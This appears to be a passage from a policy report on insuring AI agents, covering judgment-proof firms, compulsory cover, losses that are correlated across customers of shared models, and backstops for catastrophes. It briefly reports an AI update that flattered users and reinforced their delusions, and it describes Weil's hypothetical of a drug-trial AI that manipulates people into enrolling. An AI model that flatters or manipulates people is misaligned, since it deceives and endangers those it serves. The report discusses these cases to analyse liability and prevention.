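These cases share several features that made it easier for insurers to improve safety. AI agents fully meet none of them yet.

| Condition | Example | Do agents meet it in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| The technology stays the same long enough to learn from | A fuel tank stays in the ground for decades | No. A developer can change an agent's model or tools several times in a policy year |
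| Someone pools data on claims | Anaesthesiologists studied malpractice claims from across the country | No. Insurers have no shared database of agent incidents |
| People know what prevents the accident | A double-walled tank resists corrosion | Partly. Payment limits and backups reduce some losses, but nobody can reliably prevent all of a model's mistakes |
| Insurers are few or cooperate | Car insurers jointly fund crash tests | Mostly not. AIUC and others have proposed shared standards, but insurers compete and use different terms |
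| It is clear who must pay | Federal rules made tank owners responsible for clean-ups | Partly. A firm usually answers for bad work it does for a client, but courts have yet to settle who pays for many other agent losses |

Insurers don't always need all five. Michigan's tank insurers competed with one another, yet their prices still seem to have improved safety. A tank's age and material were easy to check and predicted leaks well, so each insurer could profit by charging more for old steel tanks. Fire insurers didn't need clear liability because they covered the policyholder's own building. Cover for a firm's own losses from an AI agent, such as the cost of repairing corrupted ledgers, doesn't need it either.

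This list of conditions also comes mostly from successes, which makes it easy to mistake a coincidence for a cause. Cyber insurance fits the pattern, since it lacked pooled data and a stable threat and had disappointing results. But a handful of cases can't show which condition matters most.

A payment limit enforced by the bank is probably an AI agent's closest equivalent to a double-walled tank. The limit stays in place when the developer changes the model, and insurers can easily calculate its effect on the largest possible payment, so they could start offering discounts for it without waiting for years of claims.

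Human approval is more like anaesthesia, where safety depends on someone paying attention. Eichhorn says the real purpose of the standards was to make doctors watch their patients continuously, and the devices were a means to that end. The bookkeeping firm could use a similar device to alert the approver whenever an account number differs from the one on past invoices. The alerts would need to be selective. Islam and Auerbach cite an intensive care study in which an alarm sounded every 37 minutes and 72% of the alarms led to no change in treatment.

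## Compulsory insurance and firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Michigan's tank owners bought insurance because federal rules required them to prove they could pay for a clean-up. Most firms that use AI agents face no such rule, and those least able to pay for the harm they cause have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily.

Lawyers call a person or firm judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. This person can lose only $30,000, so the threat of owing the other $70,000 doesn't deter them. Shavell showed that judgment-proof people take too little care and engage in too many risky activities, because their victims bear some of the cost. A company can make itself judgment-proof on purpose by putting a risky business in a subsidiary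 with few assets.

### A firm with $400,000 to lose

The larger bookkeeping firm's agent has a 4% chance each year of causing a client a $1 million loss, and human approval would cut this to 1% for $20,000 a year. If the firm can pay for the whole loss, approval reduces its expected loss by $30,000 a year, which is more than approval costs, so the firm uses it. But if the firm has only $400,000 in assets and no insurance, approval reduces its own expected loss by only $12,000, from $16,000 to $4,000. The firm therefore won't spend $20,000 on approval. If the agent then causes the loss, the firm goes bankrupt and the client never recovers the other $600,000.

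The firm would need about $667,000 in assets for approval to be worth its cost. Negligence law lowers this threshold, because a firm that has taken reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would accept approval as reasonable care, approval removes the firm's whole expected liability, and $500,000 in assets is enough, though with $400,000 the firm still would not seek approval.

The firm also has little reason to buy insurance. Even if an insurer charged only enough to cover its expected claims, a $1 million policy would cost $40,000 a year without approval, and $24,000 of that would cover harm the firm could not have paid for. Shavell found that people who dislike risk buy no liability insurance if their assets are below a certain level.

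Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that a firm at risk of bankruptcy may take too much care as well as too little, because limited assets can also lower the firm's own cost of taking care. Suppose a firm has $100,000 and a 90% chance of causing a $110,000 loss. For $25,000 it can cut the chance to 70%, which prevents only $22,000 of expected harm. The precaution is wasteful, but it reduces the firm's own expected costs from $90,000 to $77,500, because the firm then has only $75,000 left to lose.

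This matters much less when accidents are rare. If the bookkeeping firm pays for approval, it has $20,000 less to lose in an accident, but the chance of an accident is now 1% a year, so the reduction is worth only $200 a year. Trout also notes that the effect applies to care that makes accidents less likely, not to care that makes them less severe.

### What compulsory cover changes

Suppose the law requires the firm to insure the full $1 million, and insurers pay out 60% of their premiums in claims, as in the earlier examples. The result depends on how much insurers reduce the premium for approval.

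| Rule | Firm's yearly cost without approval | Firm's yearly cost with approval | Firm's choice | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $16,000 | $24,000 | No approval | $40,000 |
| Compulsory, same price for everyone | $66,667 | $86,667 | No approval | $40,000 |
| Compulsory, 25% discount for approval | $66,667 | $70,000 | No approval | $40,000 |
| Compulsory, price fully reflects approval | $66,667 | $36,667 | Approval | $10,000 |

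Insurance at a flat price repays the client in full but doesn't make the agent safer. It can even make some firms less careful. An uninsured firm with $800,000 in assets pays the $20,000 for an approver because approval saves it $24,000 a year. If the law makes the firm buy full cover at a flat price, approval no longer saves it money, so it drops the approver. Compulsory car insurance may have made some drivers less careful in a similar way.

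A flat-price mandate can still prevent harm by making firms use agents less. If an agent saves the firm $50,000 a year in staff time, the uninsured firm will use it despite a $16,000 expected loss. A $66,667 premium would make the firm go back to human bookkeepers. If the premium fully reflected how much approval reduces the risk, the firm could keep the agent, add the approver and come out $13,333 ahead.

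Shavell expected insurers to reward care mainly when it involves equipment they can check cheaply, and to struggle when it depends on how people behave, such as how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. An insurance mandate for AI agents is therefore more likely to spread payment limits enforced by a bank than careful human approval.

### Insurance or a minimum level of assets

The law could instead require firms to own enough to pay for the harm they might cause. Shavell (2005) compared this approach with compulsory insurance in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. In his model, people choose whether to take part in a risky activity and how careful to be. Under the insurance rule, they can count their own assets towards the required amount and insure only the shortfall.

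If insurers can observe how much care is taken and set premiums accordingly, the best insurance requirement always beats the best asset requirement. An asset requirement doesn't make those who meet it more careful, and it shuts out people who could afford the premium but not the whole loss. Requiring the bookkeeping firm to own $1 million would stop it from using the agent, even though it could insure the agent for $16,667 with approval in place.

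If insurers can't observe care, either compulsory insurance or a minimum asset requirement may be better. In one of Shavell's examples, an activity may cause $100,000 of harm, and a precaution costing $2,490 cuts the chance of harm from 15% to 10%. Half the people have $50,000 and half have $20,000. People with $50,000 take the precaution because it reduces their expected loss by $2,500, but people with $20,000 don't because it would save them only $1,000. A minimum asset requirement of $50,000 keeps the poorer group from engaging in the activity without changing the richer group's incentives.

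Compulsory insurance works worse here. If the required amount is low, people with $20,000 can take part, and they take no precautions. If it is high enough to keep them out, people with $50,000 also have to buy insurance. Once they have paid more than $200 in premiums, they have too little left to lose for the precaution to be worth its cost to them. Insurance can therefore make policyholders less careful even when an accident would bankrupt them with or without it, because the premium uses up money that the accident would have taken.

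In another example, an activity has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, however much care people take. Some people gain $15,000 from the activity and others only $5,000. A $10,000 premium deters the second group but lets in anyone from the first group who can pay it. An asset requirement would have to be $50,000 to deter the second group, so it would also exclude people who would gain $15,000 but have less than $50,000 in assets. Insurance is better in this case even though insurers learn nothing about care.

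Shavell adds that both kinds of requirement tend to be undesirable when a firm's victims are its own customers, who can take the risk into account before they buy. The bookkeeping firm's client could ask for proof of insurance or hire a richer firm. But this protects the client only if it knows about the agent, the 4% risk and the firm's $400,000 in assets. Strangers can't protect themselves this way, so the case for compulsory insurance is stronger when an agent might harm them.

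### Small drillers in Texas

The best evidence on compulsory cover for firms with few assets comes from oil and gas. A 2001 Texas law required drillers to buy a bond, which works much like insurance in that the issuer promises to pay if the driller doesn't meet its environmental obligations. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that premiums depended on a driller's safety record and its ability to cover environmental costs. Many drillers were tiny, and a fifth of all drillers had less than about $27,000 in annual revenue, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*.

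Drillers had to comply with the bond requirement when they next renewed their annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months and firms couldn't change them, so Boomhower could compare the production of similar firms in the same month, some with a bond and some not yet required to have one. The smallest 80% of firms cut production by about 5% when the requirement began to apply to them. In the years just before and after, renewing a licence had no measurable effect on production.

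Many small firms left the industry. Among drillers that had been producing since before 1997, 28% of the smallest fifth left during the year the rule took effect, up from about 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, about 7% left in both years. Boomhower also compared Texas with Louisiana and found that the rule raised the Texas exit rate by 7.5 percentage points, slightly more than the estimates from Texas alone.

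Environmental damage fell sharply after the rule. Firms leaving the industry abandoned about three unplugged wells a month for the state to deal with, down from about 16. The rate of water protection violations fell by about 23%. The rate of blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas uncontrollably, fell by about 69%, or 51% when compared with Louisiana.

The figures for violations and blowouts are less convincing than those for exits. They compare the years before and after June 2001, when the law passed, although no driller had to comply until the following March. Some firms may have prepared early, but other changes could also have contributed to the differences. Boomhower checked the other rules Texas introduced in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural.

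Safer practices explain only part of the improvement. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, reports that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. According to the American Economic Association, the drillers with the worst records left altogether. A mandate for AI agents might likewise work more by driving out careless firms than by reforming them. Unlike ordinary liability insurers, bond issuers can usually demand repayment from the driller, so the bonds create less moral hazard.

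Firms can also respond to liability by passing the risk to a poorer firm. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue US wells were especially likely to be transferred to low-revenue firms, and that wells were less likely to be plugged after a transfer. A large company that faces an expensive insurance requirement for a risky agent could pay a small contractor to run it. To prevent this, the requirement would have to apply to the agent regardless of which firm runs it.

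### Choices in a mandate for agents

Lawmakers would first have to decide who must buy the insurance. Deployers are numerous and often small, so many of them could not pay for the harm caused by even ordinary mistakes. But only developers and model providers can redesign the agent. Requiring the developer of the bookkeeping firm's agent to buy $1 million of cover would achieve little on its own, because its contract caps its liability to the firm at $12,000. A mandate for developers would therefore need a law that makes them liable for more.

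The law would also have to say which uses require cover. A rule for every agent would include ones that only summarise meetings. The requirement could instead depend on what the agent can do, such as whether it can send more than $50,000 a day. An insurer or regulator could check this with the bank. A firm could avoid the requirement by lowering the agent's payment limit, which would also make the agent safer.

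A higher minimum limit protects victims better but doesn't always make firms more careful. Suppose the law requires only $250,000 of cover. If the premium fully reflects approval, using an approver saves the firm with $400,000 $12,500 on its premium and about $12,000 on its own expected losses, which is enough to pay for the approver. At a flat price, the firm with $800,000 must still pay $750,000 of a $1 million loss itself, so it keeps the approver it would drop with full cover. In both cases, the smaller policy encourages at least as much care as full cover. But the poorer firm's client would still lose more than a third of its money.

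Exclusions matter more under a mandate than in a voluntary market. A firm that buys insurance only because the law requires it doesn't much care whether the policy pays, so it will choose the cheapest one, which may exclude most of what its agent could do wrong. Lawmakers would have to list the losses that every policy must cover. They would also have to decide whether an insurer can refuse a claim because the firm dropped its approver, since a refusal could leave the client without compensation.

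Large companies may want to insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. This works much like a minimum asset requirement if the captive holds enough money to pay for the harm, but if it holds little, the company meets the insurance requirement without protecting victims any better. Trout also objects in his 2026 article that a captive serving only its parent is too dependent on the parent to act as a check on it, and can't help competitors coordinate on safety.

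Trout prefers a narrow, deep and restrictive insurance mandate to a broad, shallow and permissive one. His preferred mandate would require a few major AI developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. It would bar captive insurers that serve only their parent company and encourage the industry to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. A law requiring every business with an agent to carry a small policy, from any insurer or its own captive, would be a mandate of the broad kind.

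His earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes the liability that could go with such a mandate. Only the developer would be liable for certain serious accidents, whether or not it had been careless. The law would cap its liability well above what it could pay without insurance. Bankruptcy already limits what a company can lose, so a cap that high should not encourage carelessness. With only one party liable, insurers would not have to cover the same accident under several policies.

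The narrow mandate fits Trout's view that insurance is most useful where rare disasters harm strangers, and a single insurer could afford to inspect a few labs closely. But it would not help the bookkeeping firm's client. The major labs can pay for all but the largest disasters, while thousands of small deployers couldn't pay for a $1 million mistake. A mandate for those deployers could address a much more common form of the judgment-proof problem, if it focused on safeguards insurers can check cheaply.

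### Existing and proposed rules

Driverless cars are the clearest case in which the law already requires cover for decisions made by AI. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) notes that motor insurance schemes will cover them. California requires companies that test driverless cars on public roads to show they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or self-insurance.

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay the victim when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. If the owner neglected a safety-critical software update, the insurer may refuse to cover the owner's own injuries, but it still has to pay other victims. A similar rule for AI agents would let an insurer penalise a firm that dropped its approver, while still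 making sure the client was paid. The rule would work less well against a firm with few assets, because the insurer couldn't recover much from it.

In October 2020, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. Operators would have been liable even if they had taken care, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and some financial losses. Only systems on an official list would have counted as high-risk, so the bookkeeping firm's obligations would have depended on whether its agent was listed. The Commission's 2022 proposal on AI liability didn't require insurance, and the Commission abandoned it in 2025.

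Recent American proposals for private oversight of AI rely on certifiers rather than insurers. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes several that would use independent verification organisations, private bodies that check whether developers meet safety goals set by the state. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot scheme with up to five such organisations. California's SB 813, which failed, would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits.

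### Insurers or paid certifiers

Weil, a law professor, argues that these proposals create a conflict of interest because developers would typically choose and pay their certifiers. A certifier that wants repeat business has reason to be lenient, and a developer can look for one that is. He compares the certifiers to the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated. The government could revoke a lenient certifier's licence, but it would need the expertise to check the certifier's technical judgments, and with that expertise it would have less need for private certifiers.

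Weil proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that approved an unsafe developer would have to pay for the resulting harm, so it would have a reason to assess the risk accurately. It could employ the same experts as a certifier, or hire a certifier that answered to it instead of to the developer. The government would set the minimum coverage and make sure insurers could pay claims, and it could do both without judging whether a model is safe.

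Supporters of certifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which manufacturers now pay to test their products. Weil replies that the lab earned its reputation while it answered to fire insurers, who lost money when it was wrong. He thinks the present arrangement still works because buyers of electrical products are usually the people a faulty one would hurt, so they want honest testing. But an AI model that attacks a company's computers may harm neither its developer nor its user.

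Insurers have a better incentive than certifiers because their own money is at stake, but they would still face pressure to be lenient, since developers would choose and pay them just as they do certifiers. A lax insurer may attract customers for years before large claims arrive, and a mandate would add customers who want only the cheapest policy that satisfies the law. A disaster can also be too large for an insurer to pay for. Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect such disasters, and says that an insurer has no more at stake in them than a paid auditor does. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks they don't price.

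### Whether a mandate would work in practice

A law that requires firms to buy insurance doesn't require anyone to sell it. If every insurer refused, the mandate would in effect be a ban. Weil answers that insurers don't need precise odds, only a price at which they are willing to sell, and that they insured satellite launches before they had a history of losses to base prices on. Charging more for systems that are hard to evaluate would also give developers a reason to make them easier to evaluate, though a price that developers can't afford can have the same effect as a refusal.

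Trout suggests that if the market failed, the government could more or less force insurers to offer cover through a joint-underwriting company, a shared pool for risks that nobody will insure alone. He expects this would lead to higher premiums and more hostile relations with developers than a mutual would. For everyday agents, lawmakers could start with a low minimum level of cover and accept a bond or the firm's own assets instead of insurance.

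Small firms might also be unable to afford the insurance. Weil argues that if a company has to change direction because it can't pay the premium, the system is working. This is reasonable if the premium reflects the harm the company is likely to cause, but less so if it mostly reflects the insurer's administrative costs. If assessing any firm costs an insurer $5,000, a firm whose agent causes $500 of expected harm a year would pay more than ten times the expected harm for insurance, and might give up a useful agent.

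Shavell points out that firms can often borrow against future profits to pay premiums, so compulsory insurance is less likely to exclude them unfairly than it is to exclude individuals. A volunteer who gives away an open-source agent and earns nothing from it has no profits to borrow against. If the mandate applied instead to whoever deploys the agent commercially, the volunteer wouldn't have to pay for insurance.

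A mandate would also give insurers power over who can do business. A company that no insurer will cover may never learn why, whereas it could usually appeal a failed government inspection. A company refused by one insurer can try another, but Trout's preferred mandate would give one specialised insurer a monopoly. If that insurer were a mutual, the company's competitors would control it. Trout notes that federal law does not exempt boycotts by insurers from antitrust law, so a mutual couldn't arbitrarily refuse a developer. Lawmakers could also require insurers to give written reasons for a refusal and create a right of appeal.

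Finally, lawmakers who make insurance compulsory might feel less need for safety rules, even under Weil's proposal, which wouldn't give insured developers any legal immunity. Shavell thought a combination of policies would probably work best, because each has gaps. A safety rule can make a judgment-proof firm take a precaution, but the firm still doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so it may use the agent too much. Insurance makes the firm pay for that harm, though insurers may not reward the precaution. Lawmakers could require a bank-enforced payment limit on any agent that moves clients' money, since a regulator can check that as easily as an insurer can. They could leave insurers to price safeguards whose value varies from firm to firm.

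## Catastrophic losses and losses that strike many policyholders at once

Even when the law requires insurance, an insurer can't pay out more than it has. It may run out of money because of a single very large loss, such as the damage from an AI agent shutting down a power grid. It may also run out because many ordinary losses have one cause, which insurers call accumulation risk. For example, a faulty model update might make a thousand bookkeeping agents pay the wrong suppliers in the same week.

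Some harms are also too large to compensate. As Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?*, nobody could sue over human extinction, and a disaster that killed a million people would bankrupt the company responsible and exhaust any plausible insurance policy.

An insurer can share a single large loss with other insurers, and it can reduce accumulation risk by limiting how many of its customers depend on the same system. Neither measure helps with harm that nobody could pay for, so insurance is useful against such harm only if it helps prevent it.

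### Why correlation matters

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. Its claims will average $10 million a year, whether or not the losses are connected. But it also needs enough money for bad years, and a common test is whether it could pay all its claims in all but about one year in 200. If the losses are independent, it needs about $19 million to pass. If one model failure triggers them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, so it needs $1 billion.

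The insurer needs $9 million beyond its expected claims if the losses are independent, and $990 million if they strike together. If investors want 8% a year for putting this money at risk, each policy has to cost about $10,720 in the first case and $89,200 in the second, before expenses. The second price is more than eight times as high, although the average customer is no more likely to have a loss.

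An insurer can easily overlook a weaker connection between losses. Suppose each policy has a 0.9% chance each year of a loss from the firm's own circumstances and a 0.1% chance of a loss from a failure that hits every policyholder. The insurer would then owe only about $18 million in a 1-in-200 year, and it would have a 99% chance of going ten years without the shared failure. Its claims history would look reassuring, but the insurer would still have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of owing $1 billion.

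### Agents that share a model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. If the three split 80% of an insurer's 1,000 customers equally, each would supply about 270 of them. A flaw that caused a $1 million loss for every customer of one provider would then cost the insurer about $270 million. A real flaw would probably hurt only some of those customers, but losses at a tenth of them would still cost the insurer $27 million.

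Providers sometimes release flawed updates. In 2025, OpenAI changed its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then reversed it a week later because the model had begun flattering users and reinforcing their delusions. Trout and colleagues say the danger is limited because each provider offers several models that fail in different ways, and because most developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps most when a model goes offline, because software can detect this and switch. But if an update makes the model slightly worse at telling suppliers apart, the agent keeps working and nobody switches to the backup.

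Safeguards outside the model can make losses less correlated. If all 1,000 firms have human approvers who each catch three-quarters of mistaken payments, a shared failure causes about 250 losses instead of 1,000. But an automatic reviewer built on the same model might miss the same mistake at every firm. Insurers that consider all their customers together therefore have an extra reason to value human approval, bank limits and reviewers built on a different model.

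Agents share cloud providers as well as models. Trout and colleagues note that three companies provide about 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. A court ruling could make thousands of businesses liable at once, and malicious instructions could spread from one agent to another. Agents can also react to one another in ways nobody planned, as trading programs have done in sudden stock market crashes. Trout and colleagues estimate that at most fifty people worldwide study failures between agents full-time.

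Insurers could pay for more of this research, and for shared protections such as a circuit breaker that pauses large groups of agents when they behave strangely. But an insurer that did so alone would bear the full cost while its rivals shared the benefit. A reinsurer that covers many insurers has more reason to contribute, because it would gain more from preventing a failure that hits many of them at once.

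### Excluding failures of the underlying model

Insurers now control accumulation risk mainly through low coverage limits and exclusions, such as one for large outages at a model provider. Trout and colleagues recommend a broader exclusion for any failure in the underlying model, which would also apply to false output and hidden defects.

This exclusion is hard to enforce without good logs, because the insurer usually has to prove that an exclusion applies. A bookkeeping firm with poor logs may therefore be more likely to get its claim paid than one whose logs show that the model confused two suppliers. Unless the policy also requires good records, the exclusion gives firms a reason not to keep them.

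Excluding model failures could also remove much of the cover the firm wanted, since confusing two suppliers is arguably such a failure. A firm that knows this, and can pay for its own losses, has more reason to keep its approver. But its insurer no longer has a financial reason to care which model it uses. Suppose a more reliable model would cut the yearly chance of a mistaken $500,000 payment from 2% to 1%. An insurer that covers model errors could offer firms a discount for switching, because each switch would save it about $5,000 a year in expected claims, but an insurer that excludes those errors would save nothing.

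A narrower term could preserve some of this incentive. The insurer might cover ordinary model errors but pay no more than $50 million in total for any one fault. If a fault caused 1,000 firms to lose $1 million each, each firm would receive only $50,000. But in ordinary years the insurer would still pay for model errors, so it would still prefer customers with reliable models.

Such a term requires a clear rule about which losses belong together. Trout and colleagues point out that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the two World Trade Center towers counted as one event or two. Suppose a faulty update makes an agent send 30 wrong payments of $100,000 each, and the policy has a $25,000 deductible and a $1 million limit for each event. If the payments count as one event, the insurer pays $1 million. If they count as 30, it pays $2.25 million. An insurer could avoid this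 dispute by specifying in the policy whether losses from the same update count as one event.

### Where private cover runs out

Insurers prefer risks that are numerous, independent and accidental, with losses they can measure, odds they can calculate and premiums that customers can afford. A catastrophe caused by a leading AI lab meets few of these conditions, because there are only a handful of these labs and no record of such losses.

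In July 2026, Trout and colleagues estimated that private markets might provide limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about $50 billion, and almost none above that. They argue that private cover would be nearly impossible because the largest losses are so big and strike many policyholders at once. If one loss can exceed everything else an insurer covers, selling more policies can add risk faster than it adds premiums.

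They don't calculate the $50 billion figure, so it is best read as an informed judgment. It falls between the costs of two of their examples. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 cost the United States tens of billions of dollars, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost about $150 billion in today's money. Even for losses below $50 billion, private cover may be very limited. Trout cites an estimate that insurers lost between $400 million and $1.5 billion from the CrowdStrike failure, well under a tenth of the total cost.

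The market for insuring a single lab would be much smaller. After talking to insurers, Trout concluded that a few might sell a lab several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. He expects that no insurer would offer a policy much above $500 million.

Insurers can also add to the harm from a disaster if they stop selling cover afterwards. Terrorism cover became scarce after September 2001, and airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance requirements in their loans. Planes stayed on the ground and construction projects stopped until the government intervened. Trout and colleagues fear that the same could happen with AI if insurers discover after a catastrophe how much AI risk they had silently covered.

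They and others have proposed several ways to cover losses that ordinary insurers won't.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sets the price | What could make developers safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry mutual | The labs, through premiums | The mutual's underwriters and engineers | Standards and inspections that the labs agree to |
| Shared residual liability | The other labs, when one can't pay for a disaster | A formula set by law | Pressure from rivals who would share the bill |
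| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, in return for yearly payments from the labs | Investors, with help from a safety index | Lower payments for labs that score well |
| Punitive damages for near misses | The lab responsible | Judges and juries | The threat of a very large bill after a small accident |
| Government indemnity | The government, in return for fees from the labs | A survey of experts | Lower fees for less risky projects |
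| Layered cover | Insurers, then the labs together, then the government | Insurers for the lowest layer, lawmakers for the others | The labs' own share of the loss, and conditions the government attaches |

### Labs that cover one another

The mutual described earlier would make each lab lose money when its rivals had accidents, and it would return any surplus to the labs. Trout suggests that the labs could also lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies have done with their industry's safety body.

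The main objection to the mutual is that a handful of labs can't spread risk very widely. If five labs each paid $400 million a year, the mutual would take five years to collect $10 billion and 25 years to collect $50 billion, ignoring interest and claims. The labs would also share many weaknesses. A disaster at one might reveal a flaw in a training method they all use, and public anger could reduce all their revenues just when the mutual needed more money. The mutual could still improve safety if its inspections worked, because the labs would lose money in smaller disasters that it could afford to cover.

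Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a law requiring frontier AI labs to cover the remaining damages when one of them causes a catastrophe that costs more than it can pay. Suppose a lab that could pay $100 billion caused $160 billion of harm. The other labs would owe $60 billion between them, and one judged to account for 40% of their combined risk would owe $24 billion. Friedman expects this shared liability to make labs monitor one another, share safety tools and perhaps form a mutual insurer.

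Friedman's plan could create moral hazard, since a lab might be less careful if its rivals would pay for the harm it caused. His simplest answer is to make the rivals pay only after the responsible lab has used up all its own money. He adds that a lab already has too little reason to prevent harm it can't pay for. Victims now bear those losses, and his plan would shift them to companies that can act to reduce the risk.

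Measuring each lab's riskiness is a harder problem. Friedman suggests a formula that includes computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI. These mostly measure size, so a lab that improved its safeguards might owe just as much. He also warns that safety rules based on parameter counts can go out of date when smaller models become dangerous, and the same could happen to his formula. The plan would therefore depend mostly on rival labs pressing one another to be safer, and they may not be willing to share enough information for that to work.

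### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that investors put money into a fund instead, in return for a yearly payment from an AI lab. If a defined catastrophe happened, the fund would pay for the damage and the investors would lose some or all of their money. Insurers already use this arrangement, called a catastrophe bond, for hurricanes and earthquakes.

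The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want a return of 10% to 14% for taking the risk. If five labs each paid $10 million a year, their payments could support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years. Even that would pay for at most a tenth of a $50 billion disaster.

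A safety index would determine part of each lab's payment, so safer labs would pay less. At the proposed size, the savings would be too small to matter much. If a lab had $100 million of cover and a better score cut its rate from 14% to 10%, it would save $4 million a year, which is about half an hour of Anthropic's recent revenue.

The bond also needs a rule for when to pay. Waiting for a court to award damages would be accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to a certain amount of resources, could be quicker, but the event might not match the harm. The bond could also pay when losses across the industry pass a threshold, though this would weaken the link between a lab's payments and its own behaviour.

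Hurricane bonds appeal to investors partly because hurricanes have little to do with the stock market. An AI disaster would probably make AI shares fall at the same time, so investors would want a higher return on bonds that covered one. AI Frontiers argues that if these bonds didn't sell at a plausible price, this could reveal that the risk was greater than labs or regulators had assumed. But investors might also refuse to buy them because they couldn't judge the risk. Trout and colleagues say that bonds can't replace testing and auditing a lab.

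### Charging for disasters that haven't happened

A lab can't pay damages after a disaster that destroys the courts or kills everyone. Weil and Trout both want the lab to pay before such a disaster, Weil after a smaller accident and Trout before training begins.

Weil proposes that courts impose punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss, when an accident shows that a lab risked something much worse. In his example, an AI running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. The lab would pay for their injuries and for the risk it took by releasing a system that would deceive people.

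The approach works only if such near misses are common enough. Suppose a catastrophe would cause harm $H$, and $n$ near misses happen for every catastrophe. To make the lab bear the full expected cost, each near miss has to cost it $H/n$. If the most it can pay through its own funds and insurance is $M$, the approach can cover harm only up to

$$H = nM.$$

If $M$ is $20 billion and there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, it can cover $20 trillion of harm, about what Trout and colleagues estimate COVID-19 cost the United States. With 10 near misses for each catastrophe, it can cover only $200 billion. Weil accepts this limit and says that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may have to approve models before release.

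Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises several objections to such damages. American courts might find them unconstitutional, and courts' estimates of a disaster that didn't happen would vary widely. A good legal team might protect a lab better than safety research would. A bill of billions of dollars for each near miss would also give a lab a strong reason to hide near misses instead of reporting them honestly.

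Trout would instead have the government insure AI developers and charge a fee for each large training run. The fee would depend on the probability of a disaster and the harm it would cause. A run with an estimated 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would incur a $100 million fee. A government agency would estimate the harm, and the probability would come from a regular survey of independent experts and developers.

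Developers have a reason to understate the risk. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that pays people more when their answers are more common than the group predicted. In theory, people then do best by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same. The government could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula that rewards projects with broad support. Under the basic formula, a $4 million contribution from one lab gets no extra money, but $1 million from each of four labs becomes $16 million. This encourages labs to fund research that would benefit them all.

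The main objection is that honest experts can still be wrong. If they put the chance at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the fee falls from $100 million to $10 million, and no claims history can show which is right. The fee would also encourage safeguards only if it depended on them. Trout criticises the fees nuclear plants once paid for government cover because those fees depended only on a plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run it more safely. His own fee would rise with the computing power used in training. Unless the surveyed experts also distinguished careful labs from careless ones, the fee would mainly encourage smaller training runs.

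### The nuclear and terrorism backstops

The United States divides the cost of a nuclear accident into layers under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Trout and colleagues describe a first layer of about $500 million from private insurers, a second of about $13 billion from the nuclear industry collectively, and a third from the government. They suggest a similar structure for AI catastrophes. In return for covering the top layer, the government could charge premiums, require better security and make labs disclose more about their risks. It could also give insurers summary results from its classified tests of dangerous models.

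An AI version would need different amounts. If five labs shared a $13 billion layer equally, each would owe $2.6 billion, which Anthropic earns in about two weeks. The labs could bear much more than that, and doing so would give them more reason to prevent a very large disaster.

Weil objects to the whole model because the Price-Anderson Act caps the nuclear industry's liability. He thinks a cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent catastrophes. He also argues that nuclear regulators know how to make a plant safe, whereas nobody can yet write rules that would make the most advanced AI safe. An AI lab therefore needs a financial incentive to do more than the rules require, and a cap weakens that incentive.

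The government's terrorism programme, which Congress created in 2002, gives insurers even less reason to be careful. The government agrees to repay them for part of their losses from a major attack but charges them no premium, although it can recover some of the money afterwards through a surcharge on policyholders. Trout and colleagues credit the programme with bringing insurers back into the market, but they call it a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

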